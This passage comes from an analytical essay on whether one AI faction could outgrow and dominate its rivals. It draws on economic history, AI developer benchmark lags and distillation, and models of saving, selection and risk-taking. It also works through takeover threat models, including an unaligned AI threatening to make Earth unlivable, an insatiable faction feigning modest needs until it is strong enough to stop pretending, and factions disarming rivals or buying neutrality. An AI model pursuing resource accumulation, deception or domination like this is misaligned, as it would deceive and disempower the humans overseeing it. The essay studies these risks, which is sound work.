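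*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. It separated the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses it after it arrives, given the country's income. On a graph of a technology's use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

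The average lag fell from 130 years for the mechanical spindle, invented in 1779, to 6 years for the internet. It fell faster outside the West, so the difference in lags shrank. The difference in intensity grew:

| Fitted trend for a technology invented in | 1820 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra years before it reached non-Western countries | 42 | 3 to 4 |
| Non-Western intensity of use, compared with Western | 55% | 24% |

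Both trends can hold because a technology needs only a few users to arrive in a country. A country may get its first internet connections soon after the leader but use the internet much less, because it still has few computers, unreliable electricity and little money for either.

Followers may also keep catching up in old technologies while falling behind in new ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by 4 per cent a year, but that mostly the same countries led in one technology after another.

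Even before the lags changed, faster growth made their effect on income much larger, as the formula 2^(*T*/*D*) implies. Comin and Mestieri assume that technology at the frontier added 0.2 per cent a year to incomes before the Industrial Revolution and 2 per cent afterwards. A 42-year lag made a country about 8 per cent poorer than the leader at the old rate, but at the new rate it left the leader 2.3 times as rich.

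Comin and Mestieri then put the measured trends into a model of growth. In the model, the ratio of Western to non-Western income rose almost threefold between 1820 and 2000; the actual rise was 3.9-fold. Lags accounted for about half of the widening in the nineteenth century. If intensity of use had stayed at its original level, the shrinking lags would have returned the ratio almost to its 1820 level.

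These results rely on the assumption that every country's use of a technology follows a curve of the same shape, and only 65 per cent of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to keep. The economists also could not explain why intensity diverged. Newer technologies do not generally need more capital than older ones, and institutions have become more similar in quality across countries. That convergence is hard to reconcile with Abramovitz's explanation, unless the institutions that mattered did not converge.

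The latest technologies may be an exception. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the analysis with newer data and found that the gap in intensity was closing for technologies invented after 1990. For 4G mobile networks, developing countries were 35 per cent ahead. But the only post-1990 technologies in the study were three generations of mobile network, and intensity was measured by how many people lived within range of a signal, whether or not they used it. The study therefore provides little evidence of how intensively poor countries use recent technology in production.

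AI factions could show the same pattern in an extreme form. If B copied A's best model within a day but had a tenth as many chips, it would have almost no adoption lag but could do only a tenth as much work with the model.

### Have poor countries been catching up since 1990?

Economists usually test for catch-up by plotting countries' growth rates against their starting incomes. If the slope, called beta, is negative, poorer countries grew faster on average. The test is "unconditional" if it doesn't adjust for other differences between countries, such as schooling or policy.

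For most of the twentieth century, poorer countries did not grow faster than richer ones. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) argued that poorer countries had been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found a trend towards convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000. *Converging to Convergence — Interactive Lab*, an online reproduction of that study, gives a beta of +0.53 in the 1960s and −0.76 for the decade from 2007, where a negative beta means that poorer countries grew faster. At −0.76, a country with half another's income grew about half a percentage point a year faster, so even a twofold gap would take many decades to close.

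Patel and colleagues attributed the catch-up mainly to faster growth in developing countries, while Kremer and colleagues also attributed it partly to slower growth in the leading countries. If part of the catch-up happened because the leaders slowed down, it is weaker evidence about a race in which the leader is accelerating.

In *Converging to Converge?*, Acemoglu and Molina objected that Kremer and colleagues' results came from leaving out country fixed effects, which allow for lasting differences between countries. This is a serious objection to Kremer and colleagues' explanation of why growth patterns changed, but it matters less for the balance between countries, which depends on how fast each one grows, whatever the reason.

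In January 2026, Patel and colleagues published an essay titled *We Were Wrong About Convergence*, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on their earlier claim of a new era. Even if convergence did begin in the 1990s, it was slow and followed more than a century of divergence.

### How much of this applies to AI factions?

The leading industrial countries widened their lead over most of the world for a century, but none came to have a larger economy than all the others combined. The United States has been among the richest countries for over a hundred years and still produces only about a quarter of world output. Other rich countries grew at similar rates, and some large poor ones eventually grew faster. The 45-fold gap in income per person between the United States and Chad is also a poor measure of the balance of power, which depends on countries' total size and on who else could join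 the weaker side.

The historical record covers few doublings, though. American income per person doubled only about three times between 1870 and 1990. If A doubles every 10 months and B every 11, A would gain only about 20 per cent on B in three doublings. At 2 per cent growth, a follower that gets a technology three or four years late is about 7 per cent behind, but a faction that doubled every month would double about 40 times in those years.

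Followers also learnt from published research and from people who moved. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater memorised the design of British spinning machines, left for the United States in 1789 and helped to start the American cotton industry. An AI faction that did its own research might publish nothing and have no workers who wanted to leave.

The most successful followers also had the leader's help. After 1945 the United States gave aid to West Germany, Japan and South Korea and bought their exports, because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. A leading AI faction would have a similar reason to help one rival only if it feared another more.

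Many other followers faced suppression. European powers ruled much of Asia and Africa while the gap was widening, and they often shaped colonial economies to suit their own. Growth alone therefore doesn't explain this widening, which historians call the Great Divergence, and the episode may overstate what compound growth can do without conquest. The post-war catch-up may overstate how well followers would do against a leader determined to keep them behind.

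## Have leads between AI developers grown or shrunk so far?

AI developers are the closest thing so far to rival AI factions, though their record is short. Since early 2024, no model has stayed at the top for long, and the main followers have usually been four months to a year behind.

The research group Epoch AI keeps the longest continuous record, using its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

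GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models led in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

In many of these changes, the new top model came from the same developer as the old one. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the best model from August 2025 to June 2026, apart from about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. So one company can lead for most of a year even if each of its models leads for only a few weeks.

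The margins were also small. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and old scores shift slightly when it adds new tests. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. Another edition of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was first in early September and GPT-6 Astra was second.

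### How far behind are the followers?

Many of the followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

Their method gives a low estimate of the lag. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points. The top score rose by 11.3 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and at that rate a gain of eight points also takes about six months. The rise from three months to four is weak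 evidence that the lag is growing, because the gap in points hardly changed.

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier seemed to be shrinking on cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched models four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older.

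The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result. It also says the result does not predict whether followers will reproduce the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own cyber index.

Chinese models can look much closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American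 government testers found it significantly weaker than those models at cyberattacks.

Over the longer term, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14. Every model that led the index in that time was American. The size of the lag depends greatly on who chooses the tests, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, show:

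| Measure | Older models it roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own reported scores | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3–6 months |
| British government's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| American government's tests | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The American figure and the reading of DeepSeek's own scores come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the technical paper's estimate. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between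 open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Some press reports nevertheless say the gap between US and Chinese AI has nearly vanished. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6 per cent below GPT-5.5 on a set of science questions and 44 per cent below it on a private software task. When both models approach full marks, the percentage gap shrinks even if one is far better at harder work.

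Artificial Analysis's index, by contrast, suggests that the gap has grown. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap doubled from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis revised the index in between, so part of the increase may come from the revision.

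These lags also measure the gap between the leader and whichever follower is best at the time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. By Epoch's scores, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai each held the best Chinese score at some point between December 2025 and May 2026. DeepSeek went from 7 points behind the best model in December to 12 behind in late April, though OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro only the day before. A particular rival like B could therefore fall behind even if the best follower's average lag stayed the same.

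### What does the leaderboard study show?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. It uses LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes produce a rating for each model in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

Among 12 developers with enough releases to analyze, a 10-point larger gap to the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category in the developer's next model (coefficient 0.48, standard error about 0.12). This estimate adjusts for each developer's usual performance in a category and for general progress in that category each quarter.

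Regression to the mean could explain part of such a result. Suppose a run of unlucky votes leaves a model's mathematics rating 20 points too low. Its gap to the leader then looks 20 points too wide, and its successor seems to gain 20 points even if it is no better at mathematics. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise in the ratings could not explain the whole pattern.

A real weakness can also be temporary, since a developer that neglected coding in one model may fix it in the next. The study found that developers gained most where they were weak, rather than where a rival was unusually strong. This looks more like developers fixing their own weaknesses than copying a leader. Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition caused the improvement.

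The coefficient also differs from a leakage rate because it measures improvement per release, not per year, and because a developer could improve most in its worst categories while falling behind overall.

The study also found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons, so these developers are fairly close to the leader.

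But votes only reflect differences that voters notice. If ten models answer everyday questions well, their ratings will be close, even if only one could run a research project. The study is good evidence that many developers can now serve ordinary users well, but much weaker evidence about the capabilities that would matter in a contest between factions.

### How do followers keep up?

Followers have stayed close behind the leaders with far less computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To make up for this gap, followers need methods that help them much more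 than they help the leader.

Published research and public hints help followers, since a developer that knows something is possible knows where to put its effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch therefore doubts that copying methods could offset a tenfold difference in computing power.

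Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, favours the follower more clearly. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to pass on much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1. Training on R1's answers brought a model about a twentieth of its size to within 3 percentage points of R1 on a mathematics test and 9 on a set of hard science questions. A very small model trained the same way got less than half of R1's score on the science questions. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation closes much of a tenfold disadvantage in computing, but not all of it.

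Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Google has also complained about the practice, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out what made it so capable. Both companies would gain from restrictions on their competitors, and their accusations do not show how much the copying helped.

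The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at cyberattacks. One possible reason is that the leaders' public models refuse to write attacks, so a follower training on their answers gets few good examples.

Staff carry knowledge both to and from the leading developers. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller developers such as Mistral AI, but the richest companies also hire away their competitors' best people. According to Epoch, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

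Meta's recovery shows that a rich developer can narrow a leader's advantage within a year. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Scout scored almost 17 points below OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index. Meta then went on a hiring spree, and in April 2026 its Muse Spark was only about 3 points below the leader. Scout was not meant to be Meta's most powerful model, so the comparison exaggerates the recovery. Still, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers by September.

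Computing power alone has not been enough to secure a lead. Epoch's speculative estimates imply that Elon Musk's xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 3 points higher, and by April 2026 xAI was 9 points behind the leader.

Chinese developers can also rent foreign chips through cloud services or obtain smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely through channels such as distillation, proven methods, shared training data and theft. Ahmed reports that restrictions on rented chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine months.

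### What might public scores miss?

A public index can only rank models that outsiders have tested. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the model's public release. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch's table lists an early version of the model without a score, so its index did not count this capability while Anthropic and its partners were already using it.

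If a leader withholds each new model for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of six months means an actual lag of nine. The follower may also withhold models, which would make its true position better than it looks. Withholding leaves rivals with less to copy. ChinaTalk suggests that if American developers withheld models for six more months, Chinese developers might lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from.

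Spending could widen the gap later, though it has not clearly done so yet. In April 2026, Epoch guessed with low confidence that the overall difference in computing power between American and Chinese developers had changed little, which might explain why the lag had changed little too. American companies were then building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limited Chinese purchases of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

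The leader's own models are also doing more of its research. In April 2026, Epoch described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may already be growing for this reason. Neither measures the effect separately from ordinary progress. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers another explanation, that the gap moves in cycles as one developer jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning, and the others then work out how to copy it. If so, a lag measured just after a jump, as in spring 2026, would look like the start of a lasting divergence even if the increase were temporary.

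The gap in capability could also widen while the lag in months stays steady, because the same number of months contains more doublings when progress speeds up. So the steady lag since 2023 does not rule out a runaway lead.

### From developers to factions

Followers have kept up partly because leaders sell access to their models, and a faction that did not need customers might refuse to. But B and C would start with as much computing power as A, whereas Chinese developers have had a fraction of their American rivals'. If distillation and copied methods can keep a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power within seven months of the leader, a follower with equal computing power should be able to stay closer.

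A developer can also stay ahead without any one AI faction staying ahead. OpenAI led for most of the year from August 2025 by replacing its best model at least five times. If those models had different goals, no single faction would have led for more than a few months.

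## Do factions that always want more outgrow factions that can be satisfied?

Two factions with equally good technology and the same number of chips may still grow at different rates, because one may reinvest more of its output. If capital earns a return *r* each year and a faction reinvests a share *s* of what it earns, its capital grows at *s* × *r* a year. At a return of 50 per cent, a faction that reinvests 90 per cent grows at 45 per cent a year, and one that reinvests 60 per cent grows at 30 per cent. If they start level and grow continuously, the faction that reinvests more is about 20 times as large as the other after 20 years. At a return of 5 per cent, it would be only 1.35 times as large.

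The ratio after *t* years is exp((*s*₁ − *s*₂) × *r* × *t*), so a higher return magnifies any difference in thrift:

| Return on capital | 90% reinvested against 60%, after 20 years | 90% against 85%, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.35 × | 1.05 × |
| 50% | 20 × | 1.6 × |
| 200% | 163,000 × | 7.4 × |

Fast growth can make even a small difference in thrift decisive within a few decades, but only if there is room for that much growth. In the bottom right-hand case, even the less thrifty faction would have to grow almost 600 trillion-fold.

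A goal is insatiable if more resources always serve it better, and satiable if a limited amount fulfils it completely or almost completely. An insatiable faction always has a use for more resources, but it doesn't necessarily reinvest more than a satiable faction or outgrow it. A faction that wanted as many statues as possible this year would spend everything on statues and stop growing, while one that wanted a single statue to be standing in a thousand years might reinvest nearly everything to protect it.

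### The most patient household

In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some households are more patient than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital and the rest will live at subsistence level. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

Economists measure impatience by a discount rate. At a rate of 4 per cent, a household values a benefit next year about 4 per cent less than one today. It saves while its capital earns more than its discount rate, and draws it down while it earns less. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls. Suppose one household has a discount rate of 3 per cent and all the others 4 per cent. Once the return drops below 4 per cent, the others run down their capital while the patient household keeps saving, until the return reaches 3 per cent. The patient household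 then owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

Becker assumed that households have fixed discount rates and cannot borrow against future wages. His result describes a steady state, and later economists found cases in which the economy cycles and never reaches one. If households become less patient as they get richer, several can own capital permanently.

An AI faction that ran down its capital would be worse off than Becker's impatient households, because its workers run on its chips and it would have no separate wage income.

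### Which investors survive?

Unlike Becker's households, investors face uncertainty, and Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that markets drive out those who predict badly. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, starts from a complication that Lawrence Blume and David Easley had found in 1992. If all investors have the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period end up with everything. If nobody does this, an accurate predictor can lose to an inaccurate one, for instance by betting far too much despite knowing the odds.

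In Sandroni's model, investors choose how much to save, and among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to investors who differ in patience. They found that when wealth is allocated so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, an investor's survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on appetite for wealth or fear of losing it.

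Patience can make up for poor predictions. Suppose investors bet once a year on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the model, the wealth of an investor who thinks the coin is fair shrinks relative to an accurate rival's by about 2 per cent a year. He could offset this with a discount rate two percentage points lower than his rival's.

These results require complete markets, in which investors can trade a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley found that appetites can affect survival when some of these claims are missing. In later work, they showed that the conditions for survival in all three papers are necessary but not sufficient, so an investor can meet them and still disappear.

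AI factions would have nothing like complete markets. For example, B could hardly buy a contract that paid out if A destroyed all of B's data centres, because B would no longer exist to collect. The results therefore support the claim that greed brings no automatic advantage more strongly than the claim that patience and good predictions will decide the outcome.

### When everything grows

The 2006 theorem also assumes that total output stays within fixed limits. If output grows, appetites matter even in complete markets. In the standard economic model of saving, a household's wealth eventually grows at the rate

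(*r* − ρ)/γ

Here ρ is the discount rate, and γ measures how quickly extra resources lose their value. If γ is 0, every unit is worth the same. If γ is 1, every doubling is worth the same. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so a limited amount fulfils the goal almost completely.

| Faction | ρ | γ | Growth at a 50% return | Growth at a 200% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
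| Patient, insatiable | 5% | 1 | 45% | 195% |
| Impatient, insatiable | 20% | 1 | 30% | 180% |
| Patient, satiable | 5% | 2 | 22.5% | 97.5% |

At a 50 per cent return, the two insatiable factions reinvest 90 and 60 per cent of their output, as in the opening example. At a 200 per cent return, they gain more by waiting, so they reinvest 97.5 and 90 per cent. Their growth rates still differ by 15 percentage points, so after 20 years the more patient faction would again be 20 times as large as the other. If both had kept reinvesting 90 and 60 per cent, it would be 163,000 times as large. Faster growth therefore magnifies the effect of a difference in saving only if factions keep reinvesting the same share of their output however much they could gain by waiting. In a takeoff that lasted two years, even this large difference in patience would make one faction only 1.35 times as large as the other.

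The satiable faction falls further behind as the return rises, because it always grows half as fast as the patient insatiable one. This is the best economic argument that insatiable factions win. It depends on the satiable faction wanting to consume throughout the race, as human households do. A satiable faction that cared only about the final outcome could still reinvest everything until the end.

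Nobody knows what discount rate an AI faction would have. If its systems thought a hundred times as fast as people and discounted by their own experience of time, a rate of 5 per cent would become 500 per cent per calendar year. Such a faction might grow slowly even if it wanted the whole universe.

### Selection at the frontier

A faction's goals might also change under competition. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled civilisations that spread from star to star by launching "seeds", which start new colonies that launch more seeds. In the model, nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first colonists to arrive keep what they find. Hanson assumed that colonists vary in their values, act independently, and have been spreading long enough for competition to select among them.

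Selection at the front of the wave favors colonies that multiply less in order to move faster. If the colonies there are multiplying, some could give up part of that increase for speed, perhaps by leaving each star sooner with fewer seeds. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until each colony's seeds found, on average, only one new colony.

The winners in this model are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave, which resembles Ramsey's conjecture. But they do not try to own as much as possible, because they leave behind resources that cannot support fast growth, and few of them stay to use the stars they have passed. At the front of the wave, a faction that wanted only to keep moving would outpace one that wanted to own and enjoy everything.

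In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined such competition leading uploaded people to hand over more and more of their mental work to efficient specialised modules, until nobody conscious was left. He thought only a singleton could reliably prevent this kind of outcome, because a group that held back alone would lose ground to those that did not.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the argument to AI. Natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. He therefore expected the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable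 systems counts as selfish in this sense, even if it intends no harm.

That argument concerns AIs and humans, and it is less useful for predicting which of several AI factions would win, because A, B and C could all be equally selfish towards humans. Selection also needs many competitors or many generations, and three factions that each grow a thousandfold provide few of either. *Space races* makes a similar objection to Hanson's model. Colonists in his model travel short distances and go through many generations, whereas seeds that crossed very long distances would go through only a few, leaving less time for selection to act.

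Goals can also survive copying much better than genes do. Software can compare several copies of itself and correct errors, so a faction that can be satisfied need not gradually become insatiable just because it copies itself. Training new models is riskier because their goals may vary slightly. If the models that seek more chips for themselves end up running more copies, selection could make the faction harder to satisfy even without outside pressure.

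Hanson (2008) thought the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In biology, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales. A faction that kept one goal across all its copies would coordinate on a far larger scale than any tribe. Selection could then act only between factions, unless the factions also agreed to limit competition.

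### Can a satiable faction keep its share?

Suppose B produces 100 units in the first year and needs 1 unit every year to fulfil its goal completely. It can reinvest the rest, and as it grows, that 1 unit becomes a smaller share of its output. If returns are constant, a rival that started level and reinvested everything would end up about 1 per cent larger than B, and the percentage gap would then stop widening. If B instead spent 1 per cent of its output every year, it would fall behind without limit.

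So B could keep up with A, but it might not want to. Once B has its 1 unit, more resources do not directly serve its goal, and its main reason to keep growing is safety. B may fear that A, being insatiable, will eventually take everything, and what B needs for defence depends on A's size. B might then reinvest almost as much as A for as long as A kept growing.

If B trusted A to leave it alone, B might stop growing. A would then outgrow it many times over, and B would have lost nothing it cared about. Humans who had relied on B to keep A in check would be worse off.

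Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave a more general reason why goals might not affect growth. He supposed that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The humans would aim for flexible influence, meaning resources they could later use for whatever they turned out to want. If the same holds for rival factions, B could grow as fast as A by copying A's methods, and decide afterwards how to use the resources it gained.

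The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible. Competition between AI factions is less symmetrical than such a game, and Christiano offered his version only as an assumption for the sake of argument.

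He discussed several exceptions. If people cannot build AI that serves them as well as an unaligned AI serves itself, they cannot copy its strategy. Because humans are fragile, an AI could also threaten to make the Earth unlivable, and people might have no equally frightening threat in return. In the comments, he added that many people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

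People may also care less than the AI about the distant future. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the dynamics, much like B's 1 per cent. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of what the universe has to offer, if people would on reflection have cared more about the long term. He also saw a conflict between following a user's short-term wishes and planning well enough to compete. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as to gain influence and keep the user in control of it. He shared Dai's worry about people neglecting the long term.

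Human fragility matters less in a contest between AI factions, because none of them needs air or food. The difficulty of building trustworthy AI still matters about as much, because each faction has to train successors that share its goal. A satiable faction might be slower to train them, since it could lose everything if a successor had the wrong goal and would gain little from a more capable one.

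The assumption also holds only for factions of similar size. If returns increase with size, B cannot match the growth rate of a larger A even if it copies A's methods exactly, and its 1 per cent disadvantage could widen.

### Staking everything

Attitudes to risk may set factions apart more than thrift does. Suppose a faction can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins 60 per cent of the time. If it values every unit of resources equally, it stakes everything in every round, because each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average. After 20 rounds, it has a 0.6²⁰ (about 0.004 per cent) chance of being about a million times as rich, and otherwise it has nothing.

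In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out what share of their wealth a bettor should stake for the fastest long-run growth. At even odds with a chance *p* of winning, the share is 2*p* − 1, which here is 20 per cent. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is also the winning rule in the 1992 model Sandroni describes.

| Share staked each round | Wealth after 12 wins and 8 losses | Average over all outcomes |
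|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × | 1 × |
| 10% | 1.35 × | 1.5 × |
| 20% | 1.5 × | 2.2 × |
| 40% | 0.95 × | 4.7 × |
| 100% | 0 | 38 × |

The boldest bettor has a high average only because of the one outcome in about 27,000 in which it wins every bet. Too much caution is also a disadvantage, since a faction that refused every bet would fall steadily behind the Kelly bettor.

Whether selection favours bold factions depends on how many there are and whether they all lose at once. If a million factions staked everything on separate coins, about 37 would survive the 20 rounds, and those survivors would together own 17 times as much as a million Kelly bettors. With three factions, the chance of any surviving would be about 0.01 per cent. If all million bet on the same coin, they would almost certainly all be ruined.

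Hanson makes the same distinction. A strategy copied across many widely separated seeds can be almost risk-neutral about losing any one seed, but not about a gamma-ray burst that sterilises a whole region. Similarly, a large faction could divide everything it had among a thousand independent bets of this kind. It would then grow by almost 20 per cent a round with little risk, while a Kelly bettor making one bet at a time would grow by about 2 per cent. But an AI faction's bets may be less independent than they look, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

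A faction that always wants more isn't necessarily reckless. Suppose the world contains 100 units, and faction A has 33 and wants them all. If A stakes as much as it can use each round, it ends up with everything a little under half the time. If it stakes one unit per round, it almost certainly gets everything, but this takes more than 300 rounds on average. An insatiable faction with plenty of time would therefore bet cautiously, though a fast-growing rival might push it into larger bets.

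Satiable factions can also be reckless when they have less than they need. B needs only 1 unit, so it gains nothing by doubling 33. But if it had half a unit and no other way to get the rest, it would stake everything on a 60 per cent chance of doubling it.

Betting on a new generation of AI puts a faction's goal at risk, but not necessarily its resources. Suppose A adopts each successor after a hasty check, with a 10 per cent chance each time that the goal has changed. A's original goal then has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. But A's stock of chips and factories keeps growing under whatever goal the successors have, and from outside the faction may look as strong as ever. Selection would work against factions that bet their resources hastily, but it might favour those that adopt successors hastily, even though their goals would probably be lost.

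### Who makes the better partner?

A faction that can be satisfied with little will trade most of its resources for security. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of 100 units, and B needs only 1. If B could keep that unit safely in peace but would lose it by losing a war, even a war with a 90% chance of victory would be a bad choice. B would give up 32 of its 33 units for a guarantee it trusted that it could keep the last one. A faction that valued every unit equally would demand far more, and would fight if it expected to gain on average.

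Insatiable factions can still make deals. If A and C each had 33 units and fought an even war that destroyed 20 of the 66, each could expect to end up with 23, so both would rather keep what they had. They might also prefer drawing lots to fighting, with odds that matched their strength, because the winner would then receive everything intact.

Such a deal would be harder to keep than to make. After B had given up 32 units, A could gain one more by breaking its promise, and B would have little left to defend itself with. B's promises would be more credible, since it would gain nothing directly from a 34th unit. If B became dominant, it could leave humans a tenth of everything and still achieve its goal almost as well. But a satiable faction that did not feel safe would have a reason to disarm everyone else, and might be as dangerous as an insatiable one.

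Other factions would also have to know that B could be satisfied. A faction that always wanted more would benefit from claiming to have modest needs until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Until then, its behaviour might look the same as B's, since both would be reinvesting nearly all their output.

Humans looking for allies among the factions might need to offer B the least, because a secure promise of one unit would be enough. A could make the same offer. If B trusted A's promise more than the humans', A could keep B neutral by giving it 1 per cent of the world's resources, and then outgrow everyone else.

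## When is the leader too large for the others to balance?

If the leading faction, A, keeps B neutral, C has to face A alone, even if B and C together would be stronger than A. So the size at which A becomes too large to balance depends on how much of their strength the others can combine.

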